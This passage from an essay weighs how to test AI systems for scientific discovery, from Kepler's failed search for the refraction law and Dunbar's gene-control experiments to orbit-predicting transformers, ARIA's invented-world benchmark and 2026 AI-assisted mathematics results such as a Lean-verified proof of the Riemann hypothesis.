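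Kepler himself failed at a comparable problem. When light passes from air into water, it bends, and the sines of its angles on the two sides, measured from the perpendicular, stay in a fixed ratio. Heeffer describes Kepler's attempt to find this rule, which Kepler published in a 1604 book. Kepler drew the rays and tried eleven relations between lengths in his drawing, but all of them failed. He overlooked the correct ratio, which was in the same drawing. Thomas Harriot had found the law around 1602 without publishing it, and Willebrord Snellius and René Descartes found it in the 1620s.

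The data were part of the problem. Kepler's table of angles went back almost unchanged to Ptolemy in the second century, and somebody had smoothed the figures so that each step was exactly half a degree smaller than the one before. Kepler noticed this, but a program that simply looked for the best formula would have found a quadratic law that fits the table perfectly and is wrong. Testers who give a machine only historical data should expect some of it to be flawed in this way.

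### A hidden mechanism of gene control

Participants in Qin and Simon's experiment only had to find a formula. Dunbar (1989), in *Scientific Reasoning Strategies in a Simulated Molecular Genetics Environment*, gave people a problem in which they also had to choose experiments and give up an assumption. The problem was based on a discovery by François Jacob and Jacques Monod, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1965 for their work. The bacterium *E. coli* makes the enzymes that break down lactose, a sugar, only when lactose is present, and Jacob and Monod discovered that regulator genes hold back production until then.

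Dunbar taught twenty McGill University students, who had each taken one introductory biology course, how one gene can switch others on. He then gave them three new genes, I, O and P, and asked how a bacterium controlled its production of an enzyme. In a computer-simulated laboratory, the students could remove genes, change the amount of lactose and measure the enzyme output. The correct answer was that I and O keep production off until lactose is present, while P has no effect.

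All of the students began by looking for a gene that switches production on. If they removed such a gene, production should have stopped, but it never did. Without I or O, the bacteria made a large, fixed amount of enzyme, even when there was no lactose at all. What the students did next largely determined whether they found the answer:

| Response to the surprise | Students | Found that genes switch production off |
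|---|---|---|
| Decided that low output was as good as none, and credited P | 6 | 0 |
| Kept searching for an experiment in which production stopped | 7 | 0 |
| Tried to explain the surprising results | 7 | 5 |

The students who succeeded did not take significantly longer or do significantly more experiments than the others. The six who chose P, the one gene with no effect, had each done at least one experiment that ruled it out. Only two of the five successful students also worked out that O has to be on the same chromosome as the genes it controls.

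Dunbar sorted the students into these groups after watching what they did, so the table alone doesn't prove that trying to explain the surprise caused their success. His second experiment is better evidence. He changed P so that it really did switch production on, and left I and O as they were. This made the full mechanism more complicated, but 14 of 20 new students discovered what I and O did, compared with five before. They took 38 minutes on average instead of 60. Most of the successful students first found P's role, which was what they had been looking for, and then turned to the results it didn't explain.

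Students from the same population did much better after a small change in the problem, so most of the failures in the first experiment probably didn't come from a lack of ability. This is another example of the psychologists' distinction between competence and performance.

These success rates don't carry over to great discoveries. Schunn and Klahr (2000) note that real scientists work for years and succeed much less often than people in laboratory studies. In one earlier study, people had to find out how the "repeat" key on a programmable toy vehicle worked, which took a single insight and about half an hour. The number typed after the key set how many of the latest steps to repeat, but people tended to think it set how many times to repeat the whole program. Schunn and Klahr built a harder problem, with several connected discoveries, to find out whether bigger discoveries need more of the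 same thinking or a different kind. If they need a different kind, a student's success in finding Kepler's law in an afternoon is weak evidence about who could find general relativity.

### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

Programs descended from BACON still turn data into formulas, but they no longer get most of the attention. In *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) observe that the best-known scientific AI systems now make accurate predictions without producing an explicit law. For example, AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and GraphCast predicts the weather. They compare these systems to ancient astronomers who could forecast eclipses without a theory of gravity, and attribute the absence of explicit laws to what developers choose to build rather than to a fixed limit of AI.

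A system trained only to predict might still learn the underlying law. To test this, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, to predict the paths of planets in simulated solar systems. Its predictions became very accurate, and the team then tested whether it had learned Newton's law of gravity.

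Their method relies on inductive bias, a learner's tendency to fill gaps in its data in one way rather than another. After seeing 2, 4 and 8, one person expects 16 because she thinks the numbers double, while another expects 14 because he thinks the gaps grow by two. We can learn which rule each has in mind by asking for the next number. Similarly, Vafa and colleagues trained their model further on a small number of known forces and had it predict the rest. A model that had already learned Newton's law should have needed only a few examples.

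The model's predicted forces did not follow Newton's law. When the researchers ran a formula-finding program on those predictions, it returned a nonsensical law that changed from one sample of solar systems to another. More data apparently did not fix this. According to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up by other researchers, gravitational force was missing from the model's internal representations even after training on as many as 20 billion tokens.

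*From Kepler to Newton* contrasts Kepler's geometrical description of orbits with Newton's account of what causes them. This contrast suggests a simple reason for the failure. Newton's law gives a planet's next movement from the present positions and velocities, but the transformer receives a long stretch of the path, and anyone who can see most of an ellipse can continue it without thinking about forces. The training rewarded accurate continuation, which hardly required a law.

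The researchers never asked the model for a law. They fitted the silly formula to its numerical guesses, so it would be unfair to treat the formula as the model's own answer. People might do no better on the same test. A cricketer who runs to where the ball will land predicts its path very well, but a formula fitted to her guesses about the forces on it could easily be nonsense too. Newton is an unfair comparison for the same reason Einstein is, and the experiment has no results from ordinary people.

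The result matters more for how testers should mark an Einstein test. A machine might predict Mercury's drift and the bending of starlight correctly and still have nothing like general relativity, so correct predictions in familiar cases are not enough. Nor is a neat formula. Heeffer recalls the Titius–Bode law, an eighteenth-century rule for the distances of the planets from the Sun:

distance = 0.4 + 0.3k, with k = 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, and so on.

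The Titius-Bode law matched the planets known at the time well, and later Uranus, but it puts Neptune at 38.8 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, when the real figure is about 30. Testers would have to ask the machine for a theory and then apply that theory to cases unlike the ones that suggested it.

### Worlds with invented laws

Albert, the benchmark that ARIA built around its invented worlds, comes closer to this. The system has to design experiments and state the rules it has found, as Dunbar's students did. Language models play several roles in the system. An explorer makes the first observations, a theorist proposes hypotheses and ways to test them, a director chooses among these, and a technician carries out the experiment. A chronicler condenses the notes when they grow too long. Each world has three to six instruments, and the system has up to 24 hours to submit its best theory.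 Language models then count how many of the hidden rules the theory contains, and people have checked many of the counts.

GPT-5.5 easily beat Gemini 3.5 Flash in the chemistry world, but in a world about cause and effect, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. The other three worlds had some rules that no model found, but ARIA reported in June 2026 that overall scores had risen considerably in about six months, so these failures may not last long. They are also failures of a whole system, which might fail differently if the work within it were divided differently.

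ARIA learned more about what goes wrong from a second task, in which the system mixes 40 imaginary compounds to make the best possible material and is penalized for every experiment. ARIA ran each of four models 50 times in each of several arrangements. In some arrangements the system could write its own programs, in some it could pass on general advice from earlier runs, and in some it could do both. None of this helped much overall. Writing a program sometimes gave the system a useful tool, but at other times the system spent most of the run debugging or built something far more elaborate than the problem needed. Advice from earlier runs could also be out of date.

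Albert is less useful for our purposes because no people have taken it, so nobody knows whether three rules out of five is a poor score or better than most biology graduates would get. A human baseline would be fairly easy to collect, since students could use the simulated instruments on a screen. It would also help address one of ARIA's concerns, that worlds built with the help of language models might be unusually easy for language models.

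### Do people and machines fail in the same way?

The experiments give the following comparison:

| Test | Results for people | Results for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Kepler's third law from two columns | 4 of 14 succeeded | BACON succeeded |
| Gene control in a simulated laboratory | 5 of 20, then 14 of 20 with P changed | No fair test of a modern language model, which has read the answer |
| The law of gravity from orbits | None | Accurate predictions, wrong forces |
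| ARIA's invented worlds | None | From two rules to all of them, depending on world and model |

The first two rows support the claim that generally intelligent people often fail to make discoveries, even quite small ones. But this excuses a machine only if it fails for similar reasons. The machine may lack an ability that people have, even when both fail the same test.

Some of the failures by people and machines look alike. Dunbar's students kept looking for a gene that switches production on, Einstein kept assuming for years that space was flat, and ARIA's systems sometimes followed advice that no longer applied. Intelligent people often get stuck on false assumptions, so it would be odd to treat this mistake as proof that a machine lacks general intelligence but not as proof that a person does. Testers can also try Dunbar's remedy of changing the problem slightly to see whether the machine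 drops the assumption.

The six students who credited P distorted the evidence to keep a wrong theory, whereas the orbit model had no single theory, since its implied law of gravity changed from sample to sample. A consistent mistake has the advantage that other people can find a case where it gives the wrong answer. Drawing on the philosopher Mario Bunge, Shalyt and colleagues argue similarly that a system that only turns inputs into outputs offers no principle that anyone could prove wrong, and its developers can only train it again.

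Nearly every adult can learn a simple rule and apply it to new cases, so the reply about the surgeon would not excuse a machine that never managed this. The orbit model doesn't show that language models fail at it, because that model was a small network trained only on the coordinates of planets, and nobody considers it a candidate for general intelligence. GPT-5.5 did state all five rules of an unfamiliar chemistry, which is hard to do without finding some rules that hold across experiments.

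Testers could give language models and students the same invented worlds and compare their wrong theories as well as their scores. If both groups missed the same rules and proposed the same mistaken ones, the models' failure would be no stronger evidence against their intelligence than the students' failure is against theirs.

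## What new discoveries by AI systems add

When an AI system discovers something nobody knew, testers don't need to have hidden the answer from it. In 2026, AI systems began to make such discoveries in mathematics, on problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades.

Knowledge can still leak, though from an overlooked paper or an unpublished draft rather than a misdated book. Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) describes two false starts. In November 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had only found overlooked solutions online. Ten days later Harmonic announced that its model Aristotle had solved another. The proof was correct, but it was for the easier of two versions of the problem. The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that Erdős had left out a condition in two of his papers, and that without it the answer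 followed from a known theorem.

### Points in a plane

The Erdős conjecture that an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026 was far more substantial. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A straight row of 100 points gives at most 99 such pairs, and a ten-by-ten grid gives 180. With many points, a finer grid gives more pairs. If neighbouring points are 1/5 of a unit apart, a point far from the edge has twelve others at distance 1 instead of four. The extra eight are three steps away along one axis and four along the other, which makes them five steps away in a straight line because 3² + 4² = 5². Erdős used grids like this to show that the number of pairs can grow slightly faster than the number of points, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. The model constructed a family of arrangements that do much better.

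According to Jeannot, the AI system produced the disproof with little human guidance. It used algebraic number theory, which studies the number systems made by adding roots of equations to the ordinary fractions. Shalyt and colleagues also treat the disproof as established. They cite it and a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found by Anthropic's model Fable, as evidence that AI creativity has no fundamental limit.

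According to the Jacobian conjecture, if a polynomial map stretches volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. Anyone with algebra software can check a counterexample by calculating the stretching and looking for two points that the map sends to the same place. Mathematicians did not at first understand why Fable's counterexample worked, but they later reverse-engineered and generalized it in geometric terms.

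### Proofs that only a computer has read

Later results were often too long to check by hand, so mathematicians relied on Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. A small program in Lean, called the kernel, checks that each step follows from the axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written the kernel in several languages, so that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another.

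Lean can confirm only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. Someone still has to check that this statement matches the intended problem, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out. Aristotle, for example, correctly proved an easier problem than the intended one.

In September OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth under these equations, or whether its speed can become infinite. This is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*, citing the Guardian, says OpenAI solved part of the problem, using $15 million and 10,000 AI systems. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic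 Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), many people found the result credible, but it still lacked formal recognition in late November.

How much credit the system deserves is in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on the same problem with AI tools from Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI said that it took up the problem after hearing that rivals were close to a solution, and Buckmaster said that its solution followed the same approach as theirs. Some people have accused OpenAI of using unpublished research that mathematicians had shared with its tools, which the company strongly denies. If the accusation were true, the proof would be no less correct, but it would be weaker evidence of what the system could find by itself, just as contamination weakens the evidence from an Einstein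 test.

On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a stronger result of their own, claiming that a fluid that starts out calm can reach infinite speed without any outside force. They may well be right, but their proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not released when Hindustan Times reported the result, so outsiders could not yet check the whole argument.

Lean has also changed the order in which mathematicians publish. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, notes that the Navier–Stokes teams used Lean proofs to claim their theorems before writing them up in a form people could follow.

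On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by a model it had not made public. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* puts the number of significant results at 706. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the rest could contain errors. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) reports that he ran all the Lean proofs and found them internally consistent, but did not understand any of them. His check therefore doesn't show whether each one states the right problem. The release is best treated as several hundred separate claims, some much better supported than others.

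### The Riemann hypothesis

One of the October results was a step toward the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

where s is a complex number. The sum is finite only when the real part of s is greater than 1, but mathematicians can extend the function to every other value except s = 1. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from zeros at the negative even integers, every zero of the function has real part 1/2. The weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which OpenAI's model tackled, says only that the real parts stay below some limit smaller than 1.

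The zeros determine how far the prime numbers can stray from their expected distribution. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and the standard estimate is about 130 too high. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error at that point can't be more than about 550.

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had proved the full hypothesis after about six weeks of work. He published 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a paper. The next day the organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organizations used several independent checkers, two of which come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect argument.

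According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology independently confirmed that all 175,187 files compile and that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. His check also covered a more general version of the Riemann hypothesis, for related functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

That makes an error very unlikely, but as of December 2026 nobody understands the whole proof. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that no journal has published a readable account, and that the Clay Institute has not decided whether to award its prize. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, so the lack of a decision is not evidence against the proof.

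### Do these systems only recombine what they have read?

Wolf and Jeannot suspected that language models fill gaps in existing knowledge or recombine it. On one reading, the results of 2026 refute this. Claude could not have memorized a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because none existed. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) expects people to remember the proof as the moment they realized that AI had overtaken humans in perhaps the hardest kind of mental work.

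How much the results weaken the suspicion depends on what "recombine" means. If it means rearranging arguments that other people have published, the disproof of Erdős's conjecture refutes the suspicion. If it means putting known ideas together in new ways, some of the results are recombinations. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that the quasi-Riemann proof uses many things people had "toyed with" but had not managed to combine. But Einstein also recombined ideas in this sense when he joined Riemann's geometry to the physics of gravity, so the description is hardly a criticism.

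Patel's question about why such well-read models made no discoveries now has a better answer than it did in 2025. By 2026, models were making discoveries when people asked for them, used much better models, and gave those models a great deal of computing power.

The Riemann proof is weaker support for Yates than the Erdős disproof, because a person chose the approach. Alpöge steered the work toward a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then got ahead of him and supplied key steps, and he warned that his summary of them might make no sense. This is very strong evidence that Claude can do technical mathematics beyond the reach of an expert in the field, but weaker evidence that it can choose a research direction. People may also have been closer to the answer than Yates's verdict suggests, since mathematicians are still examining a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro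 Maria Masullo wrote without AI over nearly twelve years.

### Posed problems and new frameworks

On the other reading, all these systems solved problems that someone had already posed. Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, Erdős stated his conjecture in 1946, and the Clay Institute published a precise description of the Navier–Stokes problem. Nobody had asked Einstein to describe gravity as the curvature of spacetime. He had to decide that gravity needed a new theory and then find the terms to state it in.

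Shalyt and colleagues, writing in July 2026, sort discoveries in physics into three rough categories:

| Category | What is new | Human examples | AI examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A solution, prediction or device | Transistors | Predicting the shapes of proteins |
| B | An equation or law | Kepler's laws, the Standard Model of particle physics | A formula for the concentration of dark matter |
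| C | A principle or mathematical framework | Calculus, general relativity | None |

The empty place in the last row is less informative than it looks, because a machine that had invented the Standard Model, the most successful theory in particle physics, would have filled a place in Category B and still left that one empty. Shalyt and colleagues say that how a discovery comes about matters more than its category. They think current systems are good at induction and improving at deduction, but have yet to start from an abstract principle, guess a theory that satisfies it, and only then look for evidence. Their account of this missing ability is close to Zahavy's claim about abduction, but they present it as a gap that developers could fill.

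Shalyt and colleagues also explain the gap differently. They argue that a computer can generate as many new ideas as anyone wants, and that the hard part is judging which ones are worth years of work. Great physicists have a feeling for this but rarely write it down, so models have little to learn it from. Training also pushes models toward whatever most experts already believe, and a revolutionary theory looks wrong to most experts at first. Shalyt and colleagues suggest training systems to propose questions, and building systems that can keep working on an unpopular idea while they gather evidence for or against it.

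The argument about judgment is convincing, and the mathematical results do little to counter it, because mathematicians had already decided over generations that the Riemann hypothesis was worth the effort. The argument about consensus is weaker, since the model that disproved Erdős's conjecture had to contradict the answer he expected.

In mathematics, however, solving a posed problem often means building a framework. In the nineteenth century Ernst Kummer invented ideal numbers, partly while working on Fermat's Last Theorem, and they became a foundation of algebraic number theory. Tao told Patel in March 2026 that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are fairly sure that solving it needs a new kind of mathematics, or a new connection between two areas.

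It is still unclear whether Claude supplied either. Early reviewers described a central idea that carries methods from the Weil conjectures over to the whole numbers. The Weil conjectures include a version of the Riemann hypothesis for finite number systems, which Pierre Deligne proved in the 1970s. Mathematicians had long hoped to extend his methods to the original problem but had not found a way. If Claude built the missing theory, these systems can create frameworks, at least in mathematics. If it only used existing tools with unusual persistence, Tao and many others overestimated what the problem required. Keating's first impression was of "completely different ingredients" from those of the October proof, while his Oxford colleague James Maynard says it is too early to tell.

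### Deutsch, Altman and quantum gravity

The physicist David Deutsch holds that general intelligence is the ability to create new explanations, and he doubts that language models have it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, disagrees with him about language models. At an event in Berlin in September 2025, Altman asked Deutsch to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, had worked out quantum gravity, the theory that would reconcile general relativity with quantum physics. In this scenario, the model could also explain how it had done so, including which problems it had chosen to work on and why. Deutsch said he thought this would convince him, and Altman accepted it as the test.

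This test needs no cutoff, because nobody knows the answer. It also requires a reason for choosing the problem, which the mathematical results leave out. The Riemann proof would not meet Deutsch's condition as it stands. Alpöge withheld Claude's account in ordinary language because he considered it unreadable "slop". Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify the proof, says that mathematicians know it is correct but don't know what it is.

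De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (2026) that a real proof must give people insight, which the AI proofs have not done. Mathematicians have good reason to want insight, but its absence so far is weak evidence about what Claude can do. The Jacobian counterexample was also opaque until people worked out how to explain it.

Deutsch's demand for a story of how the discovery was made is also hard to apply, because language models can produce a plausible story about almost anything, and a true one may be hard to get even from a person. If Janssen and Renn are right about how Einstein found his field equations, his own account was misleading and would fail a strict version of Deutsch's test, even though his discovery would pass. It would be fairer to ask whether a machine's explanation lets physicists understand the theory and apply it to new cases, whatever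 the machine says about how it found the theory.

### When physics is the obstacle

If a machine produced a theory of quantum gravity, physicists might have no way of telling whether it was right. Lean could confirm that the theory's predictions follow from its assumptions, but not that nature obeys those assumptions, and Shalyt and colleagues add that Lean can't detect when the axioms themselves need replacing. Physicists need experiments to test the assumptions, and many approaches to quantum gravity predict clear effects only at energies about a million billion times higher than the largest particle collider reaches. General relativity was easier to test, because Einstein could check it by calculation against the known orbit of Mercury.

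Shalyt and colleagues consider the possibility that AI has not found the next general relativity because the remaining laws of physics are too complicated or nobody can test them. They think it is too early to conclude this, but they suggest testing a system on invented worlds with hidden laws, as ARIA does, and on historical problems such as Hassabis's 1911 version of the Einstein test. If the system succeeded at both and still found nothing new in real physics, the difficulty of the remaining physics would become a more likely explanation than a shortcoming in the system.

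Rediscovery tests have one advantage over new discoveries, in that a failure to rediscover general relativity can't be blamed on the absence of a theory to discover. Einstein showed that the physics of 1911 was enough for someone to find general relativity, but nobody knows whether the physics of 2026 is enough to find quantum gravity.

When an AI system succeeds, a new discovery is better evidence of its ability than a rediscovery. One sound proof that solves an open problem shows that the system can do mathematics of that kind, however many times it failed before. Such a proof is weaker evidence of breadth, as is a pass on the Einstein test. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility of models that solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

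An AI system's failure to make a new discovery doesn't show that it lacks general intelligence, because generally intelligent people fail at the same task. Physicists have been looking for a theory of quantum gravity since the 1930s, and none has found one that experiments confirm. An AI system that also fails to find one is in the same position, even if it has read all their papers.

In mathematics, too, an inference from failure can quickly go out of date. In August 2026 Anthropic said it did not expect Claude's methods at the time to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Tao had recently speculated that AI might help prove it in 2050, and expert forecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Clay Institute's problems by the end of the year. Someone who judged in August that such systems lacked the ability to prove the hypothesis could have cited 167 years of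 failure by humans and several months of failure by machines. Alpöge told Anthropic's chief executive about the proof on 15 November.
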